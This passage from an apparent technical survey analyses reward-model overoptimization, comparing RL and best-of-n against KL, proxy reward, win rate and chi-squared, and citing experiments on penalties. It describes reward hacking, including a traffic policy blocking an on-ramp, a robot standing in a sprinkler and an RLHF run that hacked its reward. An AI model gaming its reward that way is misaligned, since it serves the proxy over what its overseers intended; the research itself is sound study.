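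They trained Pythia models (a family of open language models) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries and seven penalty strengths for each method. In place of the gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the one in the dataset, on 256 held-out prompts. This win rate rose and then fell as K increased. With weaker penalties, which let K grow larger, many runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as K kept rising. If the best checkpoint is also the first one saved, the true peak may be earlier, just as a sweep that stops too soon may miss a later peak.

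Rafailov and colleagues fitted the RL formula to these win rates, and its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in K. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula plus a constant, did about as well as the RL formula. The fits therefore support using d rather than K as the variable, but they don't support the logarithm over the straight line. That difference would have been hard to detect, because a win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

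Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher K under the same penalties and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. The two sets of results needn't conflict, because a larger DPO model is both a larger policy and a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models delay the peak when the policy stays the same.

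Rafailov and colleagues also plotted the win rates against an estimate of KL(π₀‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction, and they again rose and then fell. The estimate comes from the preferred responses in the dataset, which stand in for samples from π₀, so the peak's position in nats on that plot can't be compared with its position on the usual axis.

### How the peak depends on the amount of preference data

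Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards that declined less, but α and β didn't follow a clear trend. Aouad and colleagues looked for one. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and ask how well a policy can identify the best response from M comparisons.

There are two limits. One is the ceiling from the first section, σ√(2K). The other comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. If a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt, then about 2pM of the compared responses are candidates, and the best of that many normal draws is about σ√(2·log(2pM)) above the average. Whichever limit is lower applies:

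gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

They also construct a dataset and a proxy whose gain approaches σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both terms in the minimum are large. Because log √M = ½ log M, the two results differ by at most a factor of about √2. The achievable gain therefore grows like √min(log M, K), and the useful KL budget grows like log M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most about 0.7 more nats of optimization.

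The law's curve bends and then goes flat. It never falls, because the proxy in this construction is the average gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing that can't lower the average gold reward. With a real proxy that overrates some responses, gold reward will fall after the bend, but the theory doesn't predict where or how steeply.

To test the law, they used proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a Qwen3 chat model with 4 billion parameters, and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between paired responses. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with pools of 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. They repeated this with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. They also repeated it with exponential tilting, which reweights the same pool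 in proportion to e^(β·proxy reward) to imitate an ideal KL-penalized policy.

A straight line in √log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variance in peak height across the ten settings. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% matches the six settings with noiseless labels, while the four with noisy labels ranged from 94.7% to 96.3%. Growth proportional to M explained at most 57% of the variance, and growth proportional to √M at most 80%.

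However, the fits hardly distinguish √log M from log M. For the 0.6-billion proxies the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fit slightly better. This is expected, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons a straight line in √log M explains about 99.8% of the variance in log M. With noiseless labels, √log M did fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. Best-of-n and tilting gave almost identical results, but their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication because they share the same proxies and response pools.

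The fits also test only half of the law. Aouad and colleagues take the highest point over n, which removes K from the comparison, and measure how the height of the peak depends on M. They do not test whether the peak's position grows like log M, which someone choosing a KL budget would want to know.

The tables don't list the n at which each maximum fell, so they don't show whether any peak was at the edge of the grid. An appendix plots complete best-of-n curves for the 0.6-billion proxies at four dataset sizes, so readers can check those by eye. A peak at the edge would be consistent with the theory. With p = 1 and M = 300,000, the bend should come somewhere between 6.7 and 13.3 nats, and the grid ends at 8.0 nats (n = 8,192). A smaller p would put the bend at a lower KL. If the best-trained proxies were still improving at 8 nats, their recorded maxima are too low, which would lower the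 right-hand end of the fit and make growth look slower than it is. Noise has the opposite effect, since it tends to inflate a maximum at the end of the pool.

### Curves with no peak, or more than one

An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a peak. In the simplest case, described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), the proxy is always too high by the same constant. It still ranks every response correctly, so selecting on it never causes a systematic decline. Random error doesn't have to cause a decline either. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy is a normally distributed gold reward plus independent normal noise, the expected gold reward rises linearly with the proxy, and half as fast as the proxy when the two variances are equal. They conclude that the declines they saw came mainly from something else, probably responses unlike any the proxy was trained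 on.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a theorem that, as n grows, the expected gold reward under best-of-n can only rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. K rises with n, so the same would hold on a KL axis. If the gold reward falls throughout, the best policy is π₀ itself and the peak is at K = 0.

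The theorem seems too general as stated. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 80th percentiles of proxy reward and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is then 0.30 at n = 1, 0.39 at n = 2, 0.03 at n = 25 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. This example meets the theorem's conditions, yet the gold reward rises, falls and rises again. The result holds when the gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases. That may be true of an average over many prompts, but it is not true of the riddle in the first section, where the winner's gold reward also rose, fell and rose again. So a visible peak followed by a decline doesn't prove that the gold reward stays down at larger n.

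Khalaf and colleagues also give a way to find the turning point without fitting a formula. Write r(u) for the gold reward at proxy quantile u. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

∫₀¹ r(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0.

Among the responses that best-of-n returns, log u averages −1/n, so the equation holds when gold reward and log u have zero covariance in that group. The log-ratio increases linearly with log u, so gold reward is also uncorrelated with the log-ratio at the peak. Before the peak, the returned responses that selection favoured most tend to have higher gold reward than the others, and after it they tend to have lower gold reward. Solving the equation requires only the proxy and gold scores of a pool, not K. If the curve turns more than once, the equation has more than one solution, so it is worth plotting the whole curve before trusting a solver's answer.

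Changing the selection rule can also remove the peak. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose and then fell as n increased. A version using the pessimism principle from RL, which discounts rewards the scorer has little evidence for, kept improving. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a regularized best-of-n whose performance provably never falls as n grows. Experimenters who test such methods should state the largest K they reached, so that others can check a claim such as "no peak up to 6 nats" by extending the sweep.

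## Comparing RL and best-of-n at the same KL divergence

In the previous section's example, RL and best-of-n had almost the same peak gold reward, but RL reached it at 16.4 nats and best-of-n at 4.0. The constants in that example were only illustrative, but Gao and colleagues also found in their experiments that RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to bring it back down. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much optimization different algorithms apply, although it gives clean trends within any one algorithm.

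### Why RL uses more KL

Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy because it only chooses among responses sampled from π₀, and K grows roughly as log n. Each RL step modifies the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that K grew approximately quadratically with the number of RL steps when there was no penalty on divergence.

The small-step argument from the first section accounts for this. If every training step adds the same small change ε·h to the log-ratio, the log-ratio after t steps is about tε·h, and

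K ≈ t²·ε²·Var(h)/2.

Quadratic growth in the KL divergence K suggests that successive RL steps push the policy mostly in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, the steps' variances would add and K would grow in proportion to the number of steps t. With quadratic growth, an RL run at 1 nat after 100 steps reaches 100 nats after 1,000. Increasing n tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, only raises the KL divergence of best-of-n from 3.6 to 5.9 nats.

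PPO, the RL algorithm in these experiments, limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy. Gao and colleagues say that this makes K grow much more slowly in a well-tuned implementation than it otherwise would.

The fast growth of K explains how RL runs reach such large values, but not why RL gains less reward per nat, because the comparison is made at equal K regardless of the number of steps. To explain the lower gain, Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. Suppose π₀ has ten equally likely and equally good ways to open an answer, and RL settles on one of them. K rises by log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the proxy and gold rewards stay the same.

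In the normal model from the fourth section, such drift adds to K. A policy that has moved 4 nats in the direction of the proxy reward and 12 nats in unrelated directions is at 16 nats, but it has the same average proxy reward as a policy that made only the first change. The example peaks at 16.4 and 4.0 nats would fit a policy whose KL is about three-quarters drift.

A constant share of drift can't fully explain the difference, because it would only stretch the best-of-n curve horizontally, and the formula d(α − βd) would still fit with new constants. RL needed a different formula, so either the share of drift changes during training or RL finds kinds of responses that best-of-n doesn't.

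The second argument is that K can understate the optimization in a small, well-targeted change. Suppose π₀ gives a dangerous answer once in a million responses, and training raises that to once in a hundred while leaving the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. K is 0.08 nats, less than half the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. Yet the dangerous answer is now 10,000 times as common, whereas best-of-2 can at most double the probability of any response. Since drift makes K overstate optimization instead, no fixed conversion factor between RL nats and best-of-n nats would work for every run.

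### Why best-of-n is so efficient

When no responses repeat, the log-ratio of best-of-n depends only on a response's proxy quantile. Best-of-n therefore barely changes the relative probability of two responses with nearly the same proxy reward, however else they differ, so it has no drift. It could still use KL inefficiently if it favoured the top quantiles too much or too little.

Beirami and colleagues tested this using the win rate, the chance that a response from the policy has a higher proxy reward than a fresh response from π₀, counting a tie as half a win. π₀ has a win rate of 50% against itself. One of their examples has three possible outcomes. From lowest to highest reward, their probabilities under π₀ are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as in the first section's example. (The paper prints the first two probabilities in the opposite order.) The short answer wins 30% of comparisons against π₀,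 the hedged answer 75% and the long answer 95%.

They compared best-of-n with two other policies. One is the policy with the highest possible win rate for its K, which multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its chance of winning. The other, called rewind-and-repeat, keeps drawing from π₀ until a response reaches a set reward threshold. The three methods can produce very different policies, but the trade-off between win rate and K was almost the same for best-of-n and the optimal policy, and worse for rewind-and-repeat. Working out one point for each shows how close they are:

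| Policy | Short | Hedged | Long | K (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 79.7% |
| Optimal for the same K | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 79.8% |
| Draw until hedged or long | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 80.0% |

The result also holds when there are many possible responses, each of them unlikely. Best-of-n then wins n/(n+1) of its comparisons. At n = 4, it wins 80.0%, compared with 80.4% for the optimal policy at the same 0.64 nats and 73.5% for a reward threshold. At n = 100, the gap in win rate between best-of-n and the optimum is less than one in a million.

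This suggests that RL's inefficiency comes from training rather than from the RL objective. The exact solution to RL with a KL penalty has the same exponential form and the highest average proxy reward for its K, so an ideal RL run would do at least as well as best-of-n. The main runs by Gao and colleagues also had no KL penalty to discourage drift.

Efficiency here means proxy reward per nat, so a more efficient method doesn't necessarily reach a higher gold peak or use less compute. Rewind-and-repeat, which draws until a response lands in the top 10%, takes ten draws on average and wins 95% of comparisons at 2.3 nats, while best-of-10 wins 91% at 1.4 nats. Beirami and colleagues therefore consider rewind-and-repeat the better way to raise reward on a fixed compute budget, even though its trade-off between reward and KL is worse.

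The best-of-n formula gives an upper bound on K, so published curves that use it may place best-of-n too far to the right. Beirami and colleagues call these curves conservative because the true win rate at a given K is at least as high as the reported one. They conjecture that repeated responses never make best-of-n more efficient than the ideal case without repeats.

Correcting the formula therefore widens the gap to RL. In the previous section's example, where half the prompts had only two possible responses, the correction moved the best-of-n peak from 4.0 to 2.35 nats. The RL peak, at 16.4 nats, would then be at about seven times the KL of the best-of-n peak instead of about four. The correction should be small for long, varied responses. "Conservative" applies only while the curve is rising, because once gold reward is falling, moving the curve to the left lowers the gold reward at each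 K.

### Runs with a KL penalty

A KL penalty should reduce drift because it discourages changes that earn no reward. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy reward model of the same size. At a given K, the penalized runs had higher proxy reward, as the drift explanation predicts, but the curve of gold reward against K did not change.

The penalty therefore widened the gap between proxy and gold reward at each K, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their other experiments. They say they don't know why PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Judging from their plots, the penalized runs still needed considerably more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, so the penalty may have removed only part of the drift, or drift may not have been the only problem.

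They warn that the result may depend on training settings, and they mostly used PPO's defaults, so penalized and unpenalized runs may not share a curve in another experiment. It is safer to train with at least two penalty strengths and plot both. If the gold curves differ, the gold score for RL at 5 nats depends on the penalty, and any comparison with best-of-n has to specify it.

### Matching runs at a target K

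The same penalty strength gives different values of K for different rewards and training methods, so a fair comparison has to fix K instead. One way is to adjust the penalty during training. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* to compare ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model to be both helpful and harmless. They set a target KL of 0.1 for every run and used a proportional controller on a logarithmic scale, which raises the penalty when the measured K is above the target and lowers it when K is below, with larger adjustments for larger errors.

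The controller needs accurate KL estimates. With a target of 0.1 nats per response and batches of 64 responses, the log-ratio estimate has a standard error of 0.06 nats in the normal model, so the controller would mostly respond to noise unless it averaged over many batches. With a target of 10 nats, the standard error is 0.56 nats, which is small compared with the target. The target's units also matter, because 0.1 nats per response limits the gain in reward to 0.45 standard deviations, while 0.1 nats per token allows 20 nats over 200 tokens.

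The controller matches the KL of the trained model. Takakura and colleagues also compared their models after applying best-of-4, which can add a different amount of KL for each model. To compare the final policies at equal KL, an experimenter would have to measure it again after the selection step.

The other way is to train many runs with different fixed penalties and then pair those that ended at the same K. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test whether flattening the proxy reward above a reference level reduces overoptimization. They trained each PPO run for 20,000 steps, which they found was enough for convergence, and developed a heuristic to predict the final K from the penalty strength. The flattened reward needed a weaker penalty to reach the same K, because the policy gains little from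 moving further once the reward levels off. For helpfulness, the penalty strengths ran from about 0.02 to 0.14 with the flattened reward and from about 0.09 to 0.29 with the original one. Runs with equal penalties would therefore have ended at different distances from π₀.

A sweep takes more training than a controller, but it produces a whole curve and doesn't depend on a controller's settings. To compare RL with best-of-n, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

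1. Train RL policies with a range of penalties, or save checkpoints from a single run.
2. Draw new responses to held-out prompts from each policy, and use them to measure both K and gold reward.
3. Draw one pool of responses from π₀ to the same prompts and compute the best-of-n curve.
4. For each RL policy, find the n that gives the same K, correcting the formula if winners repeat.
5. Compare the gold rewards, resampling whole prompts to get error bars.

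An RL policy at a KL of 4.2 nats corresponds to best-of-n with n = 180. If the KL estimate is off by up to 0.1 nats either way, the matching n is between 163 and 199, and gold reward will usually be almost the same across that range.

Best-of-n often can't reach the KL distances where RL is most interesting. Wang and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 191, or 4.3 nats by the formula, while the RL policies they compared visually were at about 14 nats. Best-of-n would need about 3.3 million responses per prompt to reach that. The two methods also differed considerably in their distributions of helpfulness and harmlessness rewards. With best-of-n, π₀'s tradeoff between the two rewards was still visible, while RL had shifted the policy towards responses with high combined reward. Because the KL distances were almost 10 nats apart, this difference could come from the method or from the distance.

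Which method looks better can depend on the target KL divergence, even when both methods can reach it. The table uses the example constants from the previous section.

| Target K (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 6.4 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 16.4 | −0.05 | 1.01 |

Best-of-n looks clearly better than RL at 4 nats and much worse at 10, but the two curves peak at almost the same height. An experimenter who reports results at only one KL distance should explain why that distance matters, for example because a deployed model has to stay within it. Otherwise it is better to show both curves over the full range.

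Matching K also doesn't control how KL varies across prompts. Best-of-n has the same K on every prompt if responses don't repeat, while an RL policy's K may be large on some prompts and near zero on others. If it is 10 nats on half the prompts and zero on the rest, the average is 5 nats, and the ceiling from the first section limits the average gain to 2.2 standard deviations. A policy with a K of 5 nats on every prompt could gain up to 3.2. Some of RL's apparent inefficiency may therefore come from uneven K, which would be visible in a plot of K for each prompt.

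Two policies with equal K can also have different proxy rewards, as in the penalized runs. The next section considers proxy reward as an axis.

### Computing K on a shared pool

Some of these differences disappear if every method chooses from the same responses. Draw S responses to a prompt from π₀ and give each of them a probability of 1/S. An optimization method then assigns new weights w to the responses, which add up to one, and its divergence within the pool is

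K = Σ w·log(S·w).

No sampling from the new policy is needed. The weighted average of the gold rewards gives the vertical position, and both numbers are then averaged over prompts. Aouad and colleagues did this for exponential tilting, using pools of 8,192 responses and weights proportional to e^(β·proxy reward), where a larger β means more optimization.

For example, the four answers from the second section had gold rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, ordered from lowest to highest proxy reward. Best-of-2 gives them weights of 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so K is 0.37 nats and the gold reward is 0.53. If the proxy rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, tilting reaches the same K at β = 0.90, with weights of 0.04, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.61 and a gold reward of 0.46. The answers, scores and K are the same for both methods, so the difference comes entirely from how they distribute the weight. Tilting puts more weight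 on the answer with the highest proxy reward, which has a gold reward of only 0.3.

K within a pool can't exceed log S, which is the value when all the weight is on one response. For 8,192 responses this ceiling is 9.0 nats. Near the ceiling, K within the pool no longer agrees with the best-of-n formula:

| n | K within a pool of 8,192 | K by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.27 | 5.24 |
| 2,048 | 6.76 | 6.63 |
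| 4,096 | 7.62 | 7.32 |
| 8,192 | 9.01 | 8.01 |

At n = 8,192, best-of-n puts all the weight on the pool's top response, but a new pool would have a different top response. Only the formula accounts for this. Aouad and colleagues plotted best-of-n at its formula value but computed the KL of tilting within the pool. This didn't affect their main comparison, which used only the height of each peak, but a comparison at equal K should treat both methods the same way. The simplest option is to compute both within the pool, and keeping n below a tenth of S limits the discrepancy for best-of-n to about 0.05 nats.

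Tilting becomes unreliable well before the ceiling. If proxy rewards are normally distributed, the effective number of responses in the weighted average is about S·e^(−2K). For 8,192 responses, this is 150 at 2 nats and 20 at 3 nats, compared with about 300 for best-of-n at 3 nats. At 8 nats, the ideal tilted policy has an average proxy reward 4 standard deviations above π₀'s, but the best of 8,192 responses is typically only about 3.8 above. The pool can't represent that policy, so its results at large β only describe a choice among 8,192 draws.

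A single β for all prompts also produces unequal KL across prompts. If a prompt's proxy rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, K is β²σ²/2, so doubling σ quadruples K. Best-of-n with a fixed n gives every prompt the same KL. Choosing β separately for each prompt would equalize K, but the result would no longer be the optimal policy under a fixed KL penalty.

The main limitation of a shared pool is that it leaves out RL training. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies to future work. Tilting only reweights responses by proxy reward, so it has none of the drift that may explain why RL uses so much KL. They find that peak gold reward grows with the number of comparisons in much the same way under tilting and best-of-n, but for this reason the result can't be used to predict how PPO would behave.

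An experimenter could try to represent a trained policy with the pool by weighting each response in proportion to π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). But if the log-ratios are normal, the same formula for the effective number of responses applies, so with 8,192 responses the estimate would depend on about 20 of them at 3 nats and on almost none at 5. A policy at 16 nats is beyond the 9.0-nat ceiling, so its K has to be estimated from its own responses, as described in the fourth section.

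## Other axes and what each one shows

KL divergence is only one of the quantities that grow as a policy is optimized against a proxy. Because it is a poor axis for comparing RL with best-of-n, Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which both methods maximize directly. The curves for the two methods looked much more alike on that axis.

### Proxy reward

RL and best-of-n still differed in some ways. Early in optimization, RL needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues cut off the RL curves at a proxy reward of 1.6 for readability, so the plot doesn't show how far gold reward eventually fell.

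Drift probably explains much of the improvement, because a proxy axis doesn't measure it. If proxy rewards under π₀ are normally distributed, the ceiling from the first section implies that a gain of g standard deviations takes at least g²/2 nats. The previous section's example policy has a KL of 16 nats and a gain of 2.83 standard deviations, which needs only 4 nats. The other 12 nats are an estimate of its drift.

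With proxy reward on the axis, independent normal noise in the proxy would produce a straight line, as in the fifth section. The line's slope equals the gold reward's share of the proxy's variance. A curve that bends below this line shows that the proxy has some other kind of error. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between proxy and gold reward as a measure of how much the policy exploits the proxy, and this gap was almost the same for their 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies.

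Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL can change the apparent effect of a KL penalty. The penalized runs in the previous section gained more proxy reward at each KL but no more gold reward, so on a proxy axis their gold curve is stretched to the right, with a peak of the same height. At a given proxy reward, the penalized runs look worse before the peak and better after it.

The main weakness of this axis is that a proxy's scale is arbitrary. A reward model trained on comparisons predicts which response people prefer from the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change its predictions. Gao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by setting π₀'s average score to zero. They also had to correct the spread of the scores, because they always labelled the response with the higher gold reward as the preferred one, however small the difference,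 which makes a proxy overconfident. They rescaled each proxy to fit a validation set of soft labels, which give the gold model's probability that one response beats the other.

Without rescaling, one proxy can give scores twice as large as another's even though both rank every response identically. Best-of-n would choose the same responses with either proxy, but the peak for the one with larger scores would appear at twice the proxy reward. The researchers rescaled the rewards after the experiments, so this couldn't affect best-of-n. They think rescaling beforehand would have made little difference to RL because their training algorithm, Adam, is insensitive to the scale of the loss. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a run with a KL penalty, where doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

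A bounded proxy also compresses the axis. If the proxy is the share of software tests a program passes, no policy can score above 1, however far it moves from π₀.

### Samples and training steps

The number of samples n and the number of RL steps measure effort. They are the easiest quantities to record, and the experimenter controls them, so they suit questions about compute or when to stop a particular run. They are poor measures of distance from the initial policy, which also depends on the training settings and on how often responses repeat.

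A step axis is almost as good as a KL axis for a single run without a KL penalty. K grew roughly quadratically with steps in these runs, so d = √K grew roughly linearly, and a plot against steps should have about the same shape as a plot against d. With a strong enough KL penalty, K levelled off, so the later part of a step axis shows a policy that has nearly stopped moving.

Comparing the effort of RL and best-of-n requires a common unit, such as compute. Best-of-64 generates 63 extra responses for each prompt, while RL uses its training compute only once. If an RL run uses as much compute as generating 10 million responses, RL uses less compute in total than best-of-64 after about 159,000 prompts. Which method uses less compute therefore depends on how many prompts the model receives, which has nothing to do with overoptimization.

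### Win rate against the reference policy

For best-of-n, the previous section's proxy win rate is the average quantile of the winner:

∫₀¹ u·n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n+1).

Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound when responses can repeat. With two equally likely responses, for example, the win rate cannot exceed 75%, because even a policy that always gives the better response ties with π₀ half the time.

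The win-rate axis depends only on how responses are ranked, so it doesn't require log-probabilities or a calibrated proxy. But it crowds the policies that matter most into a narrow range near 100%. The example best-of-n curve from the fifth section peaks at n = 147, where the win rate is 99.3%, so the whole decline happens in the remaining 0.7 percentage points.

Plotting the odds instead of the win rate fixes this. If w is the win rate, the odds w/(1−w) are exactly n for best-of-n, so the log odds are log n. For any other policy, the odds give the n at which best-of-n has the same win rate. For example, an RL policy that beats π₀ 95% of the time on proxy reward is equivalent to best-of-19.

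The equivalent n is sensitive to noise when the win rate is high. With 1,000 prompts and one comparison per prompt, a measured win rate of 99.3% has a standard error of 0.26 percentage points, so any equivalent n from about 106 to 240 is within one standard error. Comparing each response with a pool of 1,000 responses from π₀ would reduce the error in n to about 3% for a policy like best-of-147.

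Once every response from an RL policy outscores the whole pool, the measured win rate stays at 100%, even if the policy moves much further. The proxy determines the win rate on this axis, whereas GPT-4 judged the win rates that Rafailov and colleagues reported. Those win rates measured quality and belonged on the vertical axis.

### Chi-squared and Rényi divergence

K averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), so a response that has become a million times as likely adds only 13.8 to the sum. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

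χ² = average over responses from π of [ π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ] − 1.

Rényi divergence is a family that includes both measures. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α = 1/(α−1) · log( average over responses from π of [ π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ]^(α−1) ).

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio between the two distributions as α grows without limit.

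For best-of-n, the ratio at quantile u is n·u^(n−1), as in the second section. Its average over the responses that best-of-n returns is

∫₀¹ n²·u^(2n−2) du = n²/(2n−1),

and subtracting 1 gives χ² = (n−1)²/(2n−1). The largest ratio is n, so every Rényi divergence of order 1 or more lies between log n − (n−1)/n and log n, a range of less than one nat. Like the best-of-n formula for K, these values assume that responses don't repeat and are upper bounds when they do.

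The results are very different under the normal model from the fourth section, where the log-ratio has mean K and variance 2K. The average of the ratio is e^(K + 2K/2) = e^(2K), so χ² = e^(2K) − 1. The Rényi divergence of order α is αK, which grows without limit as α increases.

If proxy rewards under π₀ are normally distributed, this model also describes the policy with the highest average proxy reward for its K. That policy's proxy rewards are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, but their mean is √(2K) standard deviations higher. The table compares this policy with best-of-n at 4 nats.

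| At K = 4 nats | Best-of-147 | Shifted normal |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in average proxy reward (standard deviations) | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| Proxy win rate | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| χ² | 73 | 2,980 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Largest ratio π/π₀ | 147 | no limit |
| Probability of a response from the top millionth of π₀'s proxy rewards | 0.015% | 2.7% |

The policies are at the same K and have similar proxy rewards, but the shifted normal policy is about 180 times as likely to return one of the responses in the last row. These responses score highest, and the proxy's errors may well be largest there. If they are harmful answers that the proxy overrates, the difference matters a great deal, but a KL axis would not show it.

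χ² is hard to measure for a trained policy. In the normal model at 4 nats, an estimate from 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 170% of the true value, and reducing that to 10% would take about 300,000 responses. At 10 nats, an ordinary sample misses the rare responses that contribute most to χ², so the estimate is far too low, as it is for k3 on whole responses. The 99th percentile of the sampled log-ratios is a more practical measure. At 4 nats it is about 10.6 for the shifted normal policy and 5.0 for best-of-n.

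### Chi-squared as a penalty

Theory gives another reason to care about χ². Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward across the behaviour of a reference policy. They say that reward hacking happens when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

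true gain ≥ (1/r)·( proxy gain − √((1−r²)·χ²) ).

If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen. For best-of-n with normally distributed proxy rewards, this guarantee requires a correlation above 0.21 at n = 2, 0.76 at n = 16 and 0.95 at n = 147. For the shifted normal policy at 4 nats, the correlation must be nearly 0.999. Few learned proxies are likely to be that accurate, so the bound is mostly useful close to π₀.

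Laidlaw and colleagues tested χ² as a penalty during RL in five environments. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average vehicle speed and the true reward was a short commute. An unpenalized policy learned to block the on-ramp so that highway traffic moved faster. In the glucose simulator, the proxy put weight on the cost of insulin, and in the pandemic simulator it left out the political consequences of lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot meant to water tomatoes was rewarded for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes looked watered. The last environment was RLHF with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward.

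One study compared KL with χ², and action penalties with occupancy penalties. An action penalty compares what the trained and reference policies do in a given situation, while an occupancy penalty also compares how often they reach that situation. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

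Part of this contrast comes from the units. The action penalty is a discounted average per step, but small differences accumulate over an episode. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the four simulators, the KL divergence between the state-action distributions can be up to 100 times that average. This is similar to the gap between KL per token and KL per response.

The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

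| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | State-action KL | State-action χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

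The state-action penalties did better than the action penalties in all four simulators, and among the state-action penalties, χ² did better than KL. The advantage was large in the grid world and small in the traffic and glucose simulators. When the penalty compared only the states the policies visited, KL beat χ² in the traffic and pandemic simulators, although the traffic result varied enormously between seeds.

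RLHF has no separate state-action result because KL divergence over actions equals KL divergence over state-action pairs there. The prompt comes from a dataset and the response is a single action, so the policy doesn't influence which situations it meets. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two are also equal when each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The KL on an ordinary overoptimization plot therefore measures both. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, so experimenters plotting such agents would have to specify which one is on the axis.

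In RLHF, the gap between χ² and KL was 0.13, less than the 0.27 standard deviation of the KL runs across seeds. The stronger evidence for χ² is its reliability. It beat the reference policy at five of the nine penalty strengths tested, spanning a factor of 100, while KL did so at only two. When GPT-4o-mini compared the responses with the reference policy's, the five χ² runs at the best strength won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54% because one seed ended in reward hacking.

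The KL penalty in this comparison may not fairly represent K. The paper describes adding k3, computed on the whole response, directly to the training loss. If the gradient flows through that term, the term's average gradient is that of KL(π₀‖π) instead of K, which would be consistent with Shah and colleagues' results. The χ² loss contains the same term plus a χ² term.

Even if the χ² penalty outperformed the KL penalty, that wouldn't show that χ² is the better axis, because a penalty changes which policy training finds, while an axis describes a policy that already exists. Laidlaw and colleagues plotted true reward against penalty strength, not against the divergence each run reached, so the χ² runs may just have stopped at a better distance. Measuring K for every run would test this. If the χ² and KL runs fell on one curve of gold reward against K, the penalty would have mattered only through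 where each run stopped, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If the χ² runs lay above the KL runs, something that K doesn't capture would be affecting gold reward. Curves from different methods that lined up better against χ² than against K would be evidence for χ² as an axis.

### Large proxy gains at almost no KL

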